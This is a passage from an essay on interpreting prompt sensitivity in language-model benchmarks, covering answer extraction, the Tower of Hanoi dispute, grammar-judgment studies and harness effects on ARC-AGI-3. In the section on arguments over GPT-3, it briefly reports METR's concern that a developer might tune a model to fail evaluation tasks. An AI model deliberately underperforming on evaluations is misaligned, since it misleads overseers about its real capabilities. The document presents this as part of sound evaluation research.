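On the multiple-choice sets, the comparison changed both how the model answered and how its answers were scored. Under log-likelihood scoring the model wrote nothing, while the judge read a written reply. A model that writes a sentence of reasoning before it chooses may reach an answer it would not have picked immediately, so the fall from 0.28 to 0.005 reflects both changes. Having the model write its answer does not guarantee stability. Sclar and colleagues found wider gaps for open models when they scored written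 replies, but they checked only how each reply began.

NarrativeQA and MATH give a fairer comparison, because both methods score written text on these datasets. The judge improved the rank correlation considerably on NarrativeQA, where the conventional rule counts shared words, but made almost no difference on MATH, where the conventional rule already simplifies expressions and checks whether they are mathematically equivalent. This suggests that a carefully made rule can do as well as a judge.

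The last column of the table is the more serious problem for the claim that prompts hardly matter. For each benchmark, three students read one model's answers to 50 questions under each of twelve templates. Across the six benchmarks, 73 percent of the questions got the same verdict under all twelve. On GPQA Diamond, 52 percent did, so Gemma-2 switched between right and wrong on 24 of the 50 questions. Its average can still stay steady if the gains and losses cancel out.

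Some of this switching is probably guesswork. A model that picked at random among four options under each template would get the same verdict all twelve times on only about 3 percent of items, so a mixture of stable knowledge and guesses on hard questions could produce the 52 percent. But human readers saw the switching too, so it is in the answers themselves, and no improvement in scoring will remove it. The study also left out typing errors and padding, and Romanou and colleagues still found sensitivity to those changes in 2026.

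The judge's decisions closely matched the students'. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.92 overall and 0.98 on ARC-Challenge. It was lowest on NarrativeQA, at 0.67, but the students' agreement with one another there was only 0.69. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge for ARC-Challenge barely changed the results, except that the standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores was 0.005, compared with 0.020 when Gemini judged itself.

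### The same replies under different rules

Scoring the same saved replies more than once is a cleaner way to measure the effect of scoring. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, one set of replies scored 54.59 percent under one extraction rule and 90.37 percent under another. *Learning to Look* (2026) reports an even larger jump for a model that answers questions about images. On the benchmark MMMU, the standard software gave the model 8.9 percent, largely because it could not find the answers in long replies that reasoned step by step. The researchers then searched the same replies for the last explicit statement of an answer, next for an option letter in bold, and finally for the text of an option near the end. The score rose to 55.1 percent.

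Neither experiment varied the prompt, so neither measures prompt sensitivity directly. But they show how large the swing could be if one template led a model to write a single letter and another led it to write three paragraphs.

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, compared human readers with three ways of extracting a model's answer: a set of 18 patterns, the probabilities of the option letters, and language models that pick out the answer. The traditional methods often underestimated the models. When the prompt had no examples and let the model answer freely, the letter probabilities agreed with the human readers at only 74.7 out of 100. A strict answer format makes extraction easier, but Molfese and colleagues found that it can also lower the performance of a model that reasons better in free text.

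Language models also made mistakes as extractors. Some missed contradictions in a reply, such as arguing for one option and then naming another, and some solved the question instead of reporting the model's answer. An extractor that supplies correct answers itself would make bad templates score as well as good ones, hiding real sensitivity. The judge in *Flaw or Artifact?* was shown the correct answer, which creates a similar risk, and the comparison with the students is the main reason to trust it.

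The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) explains that LFM2's developers use their own harness, the software that feeds a model its prompts and collects its answers, and that stricter harnesses in public use may miss correct answers because of formatting. Even if that is true, a developer's score from a lenient harness is not comparable with a rival's score from a strict one.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), which compares model rankings in Korean and English, counts a reply without an extractable answer as wrong because it is partly measuring whether models follow instructions in the test language. The rankings still differed between the languages after the researchers improved their Korean answer extraction until it failed on fewer than 15 percent of any model's replies. If a business's software needs a single letter, a model that writes an essay has failed. But that failure is weak evidence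 about whether the model knows chemistry, so a score that mixes instruction following with knowledge can't support a conclusion about either one alone.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Newspapers covered this problem in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, on four puzzles that can be made larger step by step. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to almost zero. The researchers, who work at Apple, took this as evidence that the models had not learned a general way to solve such problems. Critics attributed the drop to the answers the test required.

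The best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so 3 disks take 7 moves and 8 disks take 255. The model had to list every move in the form [disk, from peg, to peg]. A program extracted the list and a simulator carried out the moves, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

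Faulty extraction was probably not the cause here. Shojaee and colleagues used flexible patterns and analysed only replies in the requested format. The criticism by Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, concerned the length of the answer instead. (By his account Claude Opus did most of the writing.) He estimated that a move takes about ten tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes:

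tokens ≈ 10 × (2ᴺ − 1)

That makes 2,550 tokens for 8 disks, 40,950 for 12 and 81,910 for 13. The models could write at most 64,000, so they could not have given a full answer for 13 disks however well they reasoned. Lawsen concedes that most models failed before 9 disks, far below the limit. He suggests that they chose to stop, and cites someone else's replication, in which a model stopped "to avoid making this too long".

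His second, decisive objection was that the researchers had included unsolvable cases of the River Crossing puzzle and counted every reply to them as a failure. In this puzzle, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. When the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs.

The prompt and the scoring rule also didn't match in Blocks World, a puzzle about restacking blocks. Lawsen quotes a prompt that asks for the minimum sequence of moves, but the simulator accepted any valid sequence, which is much easier to find. The revised Apple paper prints the prompt without the word "minimum".

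Lawsen then asked several models for a short Lua program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of a full list of moves. He reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, whereas the full list would have taken about 328,000. He gives no exact figures and acknowledges that he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

Asking for a program instead of a list of moves changes the meaning of the prompt, because a different answer is now correct. The textbook program for the Tower of Hanoi is a few lines long, and Shojaee and colleagues point out that standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the models' training data. A model can reproduce the program without being able to keep track of 255 moves. When Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. Both results fit a model that knows the method but makes mistakes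 carrying it out. Lawsen counts listing the moves as typing, whereas Shojaee and colleagues count carrying out steps reliably as part of reasoning.

In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They also answered the objection about length. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves. A model that had only stopped early would have left a correct but unfinished list. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with 10 disks but sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12. Models also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

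Another explanation is that small errors accumulate. If a model writes each token correctly with probability p, its chance of writing T tokens without an error is pᵀ. At 99.9 percent per token, it would write the 2,550 tokens for 8 disks correctly only about 8 percent of the time. Shojaee and colleagues tested one source of errors, random sampling, by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0. The model solved none of its attempts at 8 disks, compared with 18.2 percent with sampling. This rules out random sampling as the main cause of the failures, but not errors the model makes without sampling.

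In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) avoided long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from 4 disks on and often moving disks back and forth without breaking a rule.

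The results for River Crossing were very different. When the test included only solvable cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat that holds four, which required a very long list of moves. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work. The results show that a reasoning model can succeed even when the answer is long. They do not overturn the earlier failures at three pairs, because there were only ten trials per setting and Apple had not tested this model.

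Newer models still do somewhat better when they can work in steps. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) compares a single direct answer with repeated attempts in which the model can check and correct its work. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning went from 28.6 to 33.3 percent, or four more puzzles out of 84, while models without such reasoning gained up to 30 points. Checking gives the model help that a new answer format alone would not, so even the four extra puzzles can't be attributed to the format alone.

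## The case for reading sensitivity as brittleness

Better scoring removes some swings but not all of them. When Hua and colleagues had students read one model's answers to GPQA Diamond, the model still switched between right and wrong on almost half of the questions as the template changed. Skeptics build an argument on switches of this kind:

1. A person who understands a task gives the same answers after a change that is irrelevant to the task.
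2. Language models often give different answers after such a change.
3. Therefore the models don't understand the task as a person does, and their right answers depend on surface cues.

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, defend the first premise for grammar. A person who has learned a grammatical rule applies it wherever it holds and recognizes sentences that break it. The three researchers expect the same of a language model that has learned the rule, and they expect its answers to be at least as stable as a person's because a program doesn't get tired or distracted.

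Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton make a more practical case in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). Their paper studies AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. They write that an agent that can handle "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan" is "untrustworthy for real user traffic". They also hold that a highly capable system can be unreliable, so they do not go as far as the third statement.

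The two premises don't fully support that statement. If an irrelevant change alters the answers, then something besides the task affects them, but the change alone doesn't show what that is or how much of the model's success depends on it. A skeptic has to identify the cue and show that it predicts the answers. The first premise also needs checking, because it is a claim about people.

### Instructions that ask for the wrong task

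In an early experiment, reported in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) changed what the instruction meant and checked whether accuracy dropped. The task was to judge whether one text follows from another. Some templates gave a proper instruction, such as "Are we justified in saying that". Misleading templates asked about something else, such as whether the text was sports news. Irrelevant templates inserted a remark about boiling bonito flakes for stock, and the last group added no words.

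The models had between 235 million and 175 billion parameters. Most were fine-tuned on 4 to 256 examples with the template in place, while GPT-3 had 16 examples in its prompt. They learned as fast with the remark about fish stock as with a proper instruction. Without any examples, T0++ scored 78 percent when the template asked whether the second text was grammatical, the same as with a proper instruction. It would have scored 52.7 percent if it had answered the question about grammar.

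The choice of answer words mattered far more. T0, a related model, learned faster from a misleading template with "yes" and "no" as the answers than from a proper instruction with "cat" and "dog". Even "agree" and "disagree" slowed learning compared with "yes" and "no". The models had not simply ignored the instructions, a possibility Webson and Pavlick considered, because templates without any words did much worse than the others.

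Webson and Pavlick found it hard to imagine a person scoring 72 percent when the only instruction was a complaint about Middle English inflections. Webson, Loo and colleagues then gave that prompt to people in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023). People scored 79 percent and GPT-4 scored 75. The new items were easier, so the 79 can't be compared with the earlier 72, but people clearly did the obvious task when the instruction was useless. Webson and colleagues now regard the same behavior in models as "more a feature than a bug".

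People and most of the models responded differently to misleading instructions. The researchers chose sentence pairs for which the instruction and the original task had opposite answers. When the instruction asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, people answered that question and so scored 0 percent on the original task. T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100 percent on it, which means they had not followed the instruction. Across all the misleading instructions, GPT-4's results were the closest to people's, but they varied widely between instructions.

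Prompt sensitivity, the weakness in the second premise, is a response to changes that don't matter. In these results, the models instead responded too little to a change that did. A model that matches patterns in the text instead of reading the instruction would be expected to show both weaknesses. But the results on irrelevant instructions can no longer count as evidence that models work this way, and GPT-4 had already begun to depart from this trend when given misleading instructions.

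### Right numbers, wrong comparison

*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent experiment that identifies the cues. The researchers asked ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, covering ten quantities from the height of buildings to the hotness of peppers. They also asked for the numbers themselves in separate prompts, to check whether a wrong comparison came from a wrong number.

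Ranking two rivers by the model's own figures gave the right answer more often than asking the model to compare them. Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B had more accurate figures than some much larger models but did worse at the comparisons.

Lehmann and colleagues suspected three cues: which name came first in the prompt, which was more popular (measured by page views), and which was more closely associated with words like "longest". Such cues are hard to separate from knowledge, since Mount Everest is famous because it is tall. The researchers therefore selected questions so that each cue pointed to the right answer half the time, independently of the other cues and of whether the model's own numbers were right. For each cue they then computed a ratio:

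risk ratio = accuracy when the cue points to the right answer ÷ accuracy when it points to the wrong answer

A ratio of 1 means the cue makes no difference. The ratio for the order of the names was nearly 2 in Qwen3-1.7B. A model with that ratio might be right 80 percent of the time when the larger river is in the position it favours and 40 percent when it isn't. Popularity had a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.25, and word association about 1.05 to 1.15. When the researchers treated the model's own numbers as a fourth cue, the ratio for that cue rose with model size to about 1.5.

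A simple statistical formula that used only the surface cues predicted the smallest models' choices better than the models' own numerical estimates did. In larger models the estimates became the better predictor, although the cues remained competitive. The largest models also tended to follow their estimates when the two values were far apart and the estimates were accurate. Lehmann and colleagues point out that relying on fame or familiarity may be rational when a model's estimates are poor.

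The Qwen3 models were 5 to 9 points more accurate when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Their choices still weren't fully consistent with their numbers, and in some of this reasoning the model appeared to choose an answer before it produced any numbers.

This is better evidence for surface cues than a swing in a benchmark score, because the experiment measures each cue separately. The experiment also counts against the idea that the models lack the relevant facts. The smaller ones may instead lack the ability to recall two numbers and compare them without writing anything down. The researchers made that comparison themselves by ranking the rivers by the model's figures. Since the largest model tested had only 32 billion parameters, the effects may be smaller in the leading commercial systems.

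### Agents and reworded tasks

The Princeton study covers newer and larger models. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 commercial models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents had to complete 165 research tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task, and the researchers computed:

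prompt robustness = accuracy with the paraphrases ÷ accuracy with the original wording, with a maximum of 1

An agent that completes 80 percent of the original tasks and 60 percent of the paraphrased ones has a robustness of 0.75. Robustness varied a good deal between models and was generally somewhat higher in the newest ones.

The researchers also made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data that the agents received. Most models coped with both almost perfectly. Rabanser and colleagues call it counterintuitive that an agent can recover from a broken tool but stumble over a rephrased request. They caution that they tested only some of the tool and data changes that agents meet in practice.

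Agents also gave different results when nothing had changed. The researchers ran every task five times, at temperature 0 for the models that allow this setting. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs at a task, its consistency on that task is:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

Five successes or five failures in five tries give a consistency score of 1, while four successes give only 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, so an agent that fails a reworded task might have failed the original on another try. Averaging over many tasks and runs removes most of this problem from the robustness measure, but capping the measure at 1 brings some of it back, because the score falls when a model does worse on the paraphrases by chance but can't rise above 1 when it does better. A model unaffected by wording would therefore score slightly below 1 on average.

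The measure also compares totals, so it can miss sensitivity when gains and losses cancel out. Neither problem affects the broader finding that overall reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases. The agents can often do the task, so the study is evidence that they use an ability unreliably, but little evidence that they lack it.

### The same changes given to people

Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, tested the first premise. They asked people to rate how offensive a text was or to name the emotion in it. Each task had a basic instruction and nine altered versions. Ten people judged every text under each version, and nobody saw more than one version of the same task. Five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answered the same prompts 100 times per text.

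For the models, the table gives the average distance between the answers to the basic and altered instructions, on a scale where 0 means the two sets of answers had the same distribution. For people, it gives the result of a statistical test for a difference.

| Change to the instruction | Offensiveness: models | Offensiveness: people | Emotion: models | Emotion: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different set of answer labels | 0.33 and 0.47 (two versions) | Effect in both | 0.42 | Effect |
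| Labels in another order | 0.27 | Effect | 0.21 | None detected |
| Misspelled labels | 0.23 | None detected | 0.25 | Effect |
| Labels in capitals | 0.25 | None detected | 0.15 | None detected |
| Added definitions | 0.27 | Effect | 0.11 | None detected |
| Request for a confidence score | 0.35 | Effect | 0.16 | None detected |
| Request for an explanation | Not tested | Not tested | 0.18 | None detected |
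| Changed conjunction | 0.06 | None detected | 0.03 | None detected |
| Request to be careful | 0.09 | None detected | 0.07 | Effect |

Only the models responded clearly to capital letters in both tasks. New labels affected both people and models, but they change the question, since a person choosing among six degrees of offensiveness can't give the same answers as one choosing among four. The request to be careful hardly affected the models but changed people's answers about emotion.

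Li and colleagues conclude that typing errors and reversed labels affect people less than they affect models. But in their own tests, reversing the labels changed people's ratings of offensiveness, and misspelled labels changed their answers about emotion. With 18 tests, about one would show an effect by chance. The results for reversed labels, confidence scores and the request to be careful are the weakest, and one of them could easily be due to chance.

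The raw distances averaged 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models, but this doesn't show that people are more brittle. With only ten answers per text, two groups of people would differ noticeably even if they had read the same instruction. People's distances hardly varied between versions, as one would expect if most of the distance came from having so few answers. The models' distances depended much more on which version they received.

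So the first premise holds for capital letters, and probably for separators and padding, although this experiment didn't test those on people. It fails for definitions and requests for confidence, at least in judgments of offensiveness. We wouldn't conclude that the people who changed their ratings had no idea what offensive language was, and we should be equally cautious about a model that responds to these changes. However, both tasks are matters of opinion, and people might be much steadier on questions with one correct answer, which is where benchmarks find the swings.

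### The dispute over grammar judgments

Linguists have debated in the most detail whether unstable answers show missing competence. Dentella and colleagues chose 80 English sentences, half ungrammatical, and asked three OpenAI models (text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT), "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They put each question to each model ten times in the same words, so the experiment measured stability under repetition, not rewording.

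Of the models' answers, 57.2 percent were right, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing, and 74.7 percent were "yes". The published totals imply that text-davinci-003 was right on about 95 percent of the grammatical sentences but only about one in six of the ungrammatical ones. When a model judged the same sentence ten times, an average of 1.84 answers differed from its more frequent answer. The 80 people who took the same test were more accurate and consistent than the models on the ungrammatical sentences, and they improved with repetition.

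Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules. They argued that random variation should affect how a model phrases a reply, but never whether it answers yes or no. To check whether instability had caused the low accuracy, they counted only the more frequent answer to each sentence, but this made the bias towards yes stronger. The most stable model, text-davinci-003, also answered yes most often. Stability alone therefore does not show knowledge, since a model that always answered yes would be perfectly stable.

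They anticipated the objection that the models might not have understood the question. They replied that anyone who claims a model has human-like language should accept a test that works for people, because otherwise no result could refute the claim.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, raised that objection anyway, using Hu and Levy's distinction between knowing grammar and reporting on it. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature under test and checked which of the two the model assigned a higher probability. For seven of the eight constructions, this was nearly always the grammatical sentence. The exception was center embedding, in which one clause sits inside another, as in "The cup that the runner whom the café sponsored had won was stolen". People did no better than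 chance on those sentences either, getting 47.1 percent right.

The more probable a sentence was relative to its partner, the more people accepted it, with correlations of about 0.7 in magnitude. People also disagreed among themselves. For example, 43 percent accepted "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues had classified as ungrammatical.

Hu and colleagues also noticed that people, unlike the models, had been told to press C for a correct sentence and N for an incorrect one. When they added that instruction to the models' prompt, the bias towards yes disappeared in every model they tested except text-davinci-002. The two older models still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people. For those two models, at least, it would have been wrong to infer missing competence from the original prompt, because that prompt under-elicited what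 they could do.

In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that this was a different and easier test. Fewer than half of the sentences came from the original study, and a person can judge one sentence without seeing another to compare it with. If probability reveals grammar, they argued, some cutoff should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cutoff they could find classified only 60 percent of the sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58 percent for text-davinci-003. They also found that the reply "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" had been coded as right, although the model had apparently continued the sentence and then added the letter.

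Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, answered the argument about the cutoff with a model of where a sentence's probability comes from. A speaker has a message m and expresses it either grammatically (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0). The probability of a sentence s adds up all the ways in which it could arise:

P(s) = sum over m and g of P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

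If errors are rare, a grammatical sentence is roughly as probable as its message. A version with one particular error is ε/K times as probable as the grammatical sentence, where ε is the chance of an error and K is the number of different errors the speaker could make at that point.

Suppose a grammatical error makes a sentence a thousand times less probable. A common message might have a probability of 10⁻⁸, so its faulty version has 10⁻¹¹. A rare message might have only 10⁻¹⁴ even when it is grammatical. Any cutoff low enough to include the rare sentence also includes the faulty common one, even though the grammatical version is always more probable within each pair. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical, but it may be less probable than "He went to the store herself" because few sentences are about anyone called Cordelia. The researchers predicted that the probabilities of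 grammatical and ungrammatical sentences would overlap outside matched pairs, and confirmed this on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese.

The overlap is thus no evidence that a model lacks grammar, since a model with perfect grammar would show it too. (The cutoff also used total surprisal, which rises with every added word and so penalizes long sentences.) But comparing probabilities doesn't show that the model can use its grammar to judge a sentence when asked, which is the ability Dentella and colleagues tested. The two older models apparently preferred grammatical sentences but couldn't reliably judge them when asked.

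### Unreliable use or missing ability

In each of these disputes, the answer depends on which ability the skeptic means. The small models in the river experiment had the numbers but may have lacked the ability to compare them in a single step, and the older OpenAI models had much of the grammar but couldn't report on it. It is reasonable to conclude that the models lacked those narrower abilities, at least under the prompts tried, but other measurements found the underlying knowledge in the same models. The commercial agents succeed often, so the evidence supports only the conclusion that they use their abilities unreliably.

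Skeptics can reply that understanding something includes using it reliably. On that definition the argument from invariance succeeds, but it no longer predicts much. A model that lacks an ability should fail under every prompt and need substantial training to improve, whereas a model that uses an ability unreliably may need only a clearer instruction. Adding the line about C and N removed the yes bias from most of the models that Hu and colleagues tested in 2024. Calling the earlier answers a failure of understanding would not have led anyone to expect this improvement.

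The distinction can matter less to someone deciding whether to deploy a system. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that completes 90 percent of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but it would be unacceptable in a job where nobody checks it.

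## The case for reading sensitivity as hidden capacity

In the dispute over grammar, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 judged the grammar of sentences better than people did once the prompt told them which letter stood for which answer. That instruction gave no information about grammar, so the models must already have had this ability. Evaluators who suspect hidden capacity argue from cases like this one that a success reveals more about a model than a failure does.

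### Why success and failure are unequal evidence

If a tester draws twenty pairs of three-digit numbers at random and a model multiplies every pair correctly, the model can multiply such numbers, at least under that prompt. Guessing that many five- or six-digit products is practically impossible, and the model can't have seen the answers to a test the tester has just made up. If the model gets every product wrong, it may be unable to multiply. But it may also have needed room to write out its working, or the template may have cut off the second number, or the scoring program may not have recognized numbers with commas.

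So once a tester has ruled out guessing and leaked answers, repeated success is stronger evidence that a model has an ability than repeated failure is that it lacks one, because failure has many more alternative explanations. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) applies the same caution to single items. It treats one failure as an observation rather than a diagnosis, and uses "capability" only for a pattern that holds over many similar items.

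One success does not rule out guessing. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts questions by the probability that a model solves them. Questions with a probability of practically zero are out of reach, and the model reliably solves those above a chosen threshold. In between, results vary widely. A question that a model solves 2 percent of the time falls in this middle group, but the model has an 87 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, so a successful attempt published without the failures is very weak evidence of ability.

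Leaked answers are harder to exclude, because outsiders usually can't search a model's training data. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, lists some signs of memorization in its guidelines on elicitation. A model may quote a published solution word for word, write a finished program on the first try when the task should require testing and correction, or score well while showing poor understanding. A surprisingly high score is not enough by itself, because METR worries that evaluators could otherwise play down a model's abilities by dismissing its successes as spurious.

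### Arguments over GPT-3

The one-sided inference became popular soon after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who published many experiments with the model that year, argued that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. GPT-3 might fail because of a badly written prompt, too few examples or poor sampling settings, and Branwen had repeatedly demonstrated such cases.

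A comment under the post *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* explains how the decoding setting alone can hide a right answer. If the right answer has a probability of 40 percent, and five wrong answers that begin with the same word have 12 percent each, then that word has a probability of 60 percent. At temperature 0 the software picks that word and so gives a wrong answer every time. If the tester samples several complete answers and ranks them by probability, the right one comes first. According to the comment, some of the failures that GPT-3's critics were circulating arose this way.

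But rewriting the prompt did not always reveal an ability. Critics had shown that GPT-3 would answer nonsense questions as if they made sense, and its defenders replied with a prompt that got it to answer "Yo be real" to nonsense. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tried a version with three more examples that also allowed the answer "I don't know". GPT-3 sometimes answered "Yo be real" to meaningful questions and "I don't know" to many easy ones. Under the defenders' prompt, it gave wrong answers to the questions it had answered with "I don't know". A prompt that had uncovered an ability to tell sense from nonsense should not have changed the answers to sensible questions, so the new prompt seems mostly to have shifted the errors from some questions to others.

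Organizations that test for dangerous abilities have taken Branwen's side. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK's AI Security Institute warns that testers who skip elicitation may seriously underestimate what skilled or malicious users could achieve. METR recommends testing more than the model as it is, because someone may steal or modify it, users of a widely available system will try many approaches, and a developer might even have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the evaluation.

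### Prompts that add no knowledge of the subject

The best-known example of a small prompt change with a large effect is adding the sentence "Let's think step by step". In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima and colleagues (2022) put it before the model's answer to arithmetic, symbol manipulation and logic problems, without giving any solved examples. A large OpenAI model of the time improved from 17.7 to 78.7 percent accuracy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on GSM8K.

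The sentence was the same for every task, so it couldn't contain the answers or the methods. Kojima and colleagues took the gains as a hint of untapped abilities and recommended exploring them before building sets of training examples. But the sentence also gets the model to write out its working. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes, so a longer answer involves more computation, and later tokens can draw on earlier results. The experiment therefore shows that the model could solve the problems with written working, but not that it could have solved them in a single step, which it mostly couldn't do under the ordinary prompt.

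Developers have since made written reasoning part of training. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company's models now learn to reason privately before they reply or use a tool. The famous sentence presumably helps such models much less.

Researchers can also separate reminding from teaching by making the content of few-shot examples wrong. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones, so that a positive film review, for instance, might be labeled "negative". Performance dropped only slightly on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples helped because they showed the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the overall format. Even using random English words as labels worked better than using no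 labels.

Evaluators can read this result as strong support for hidden capacity. Random labels can't teach a model which reviews are positive, so the models must have learned that beforehand and used the examples only to identify the task. Skeptics can answer that a model isn't reading its examples properly if it performs as well when they are wrong, much as earlier models did as well with a remark about fish stock as with a real instruction. Both readings fit the result, but the first concerns the ability to judge reviews and the second the ability to learn a rule from examples.

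Work on larger models has since weakened the claim that models ignore the labels. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the labels instead of randomizing them, so that good reviews were labeled "negative" and bad ones "positive". Small models mostly kept to the usual meanings, but the largest followed the reversed labels and so scored below chance against the correct ones. Large models can evidently learn a rule from their examples, so a gain from few-shot examples is now weaker evidence that the model already had the ability.

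### Gains in units of training compute

To compare such gains across benchmarks, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, expressed them as the extra training that would have had the same effect. They call this the compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

C is the computing power that went into training the model, and C′ is the amount that a model without the improvement would have needed to reach the same score. If template B raises a model's score from 40 to 70, and a model with template A would need five times as much training to score 70, then B has a gain of 5. Where the published results didn't allow an exact figure, the researchers looked for a smaller model that beat a larger one thanks to the improvement, and took the ratio of their training compute as a lower bound. Their table includes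 these estimates:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot examples | Over 26 on SuperGLUE (language understanding), lower elsewhere | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
| Training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
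| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a second, trained model | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 on following instructions, over 130 on some other benchmarks, none on many | About 0.31% | Unchanged |

These techniques need little one-time compute, which suggests that much of the ability was already present. It would be strange if 0.31 percent more training taught a model as much as 3,900 times the original training would have. But the ratio measures only the size of a gain, which can come from outside the model, as when a calculator does its arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and have little confidence in any single estimate, although they consider the estimates informative as a group. They also caution that extra training usually helps on many tasks, while these techniques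 often help on only a few.

The AI Security Institute still cites gains of this kind, equivalent to using 5 to 20 times the training compute, as a reason to take elicitation seriously. Davidson and colleagues see them as a reason to leave a safety buffer. Because anyone can improve a released model cheaply, a developer might introduce protective measures before the model reaches the level that testers consider dangerous.

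### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The argument came up again in September 2026, this time about one of the strongest models available. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by making moves. Its makers tested it on members of the public, who collectively solved every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another.

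The two harnesses differ in what information carries over between requests. The Standard harness is the same for models from all companies. It provides the information needed for the game, but the model has to select what to carry forward in its notes. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses the game record when it gets long instead of dropping parts of it.

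After examining games played by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reported in July that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see a list of past moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut the model's output to a sixth.

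Astra's two best scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. ARC Prize gives the full set, in percent:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

At equal effort, the gap is therefore between 35.9 and 80.5 points. With the Standard harness, Astra did worse at low effort than with no reasoning at all. Perhaps at low effort it planned in its private reasoning, which the harness then dropped, while with no reasoning it had to put its plans in the notes. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent without reasoning, which suggests that a continuous record of the game matters at least as much as retained reasoning. However, the published runs don't test the two features separately.

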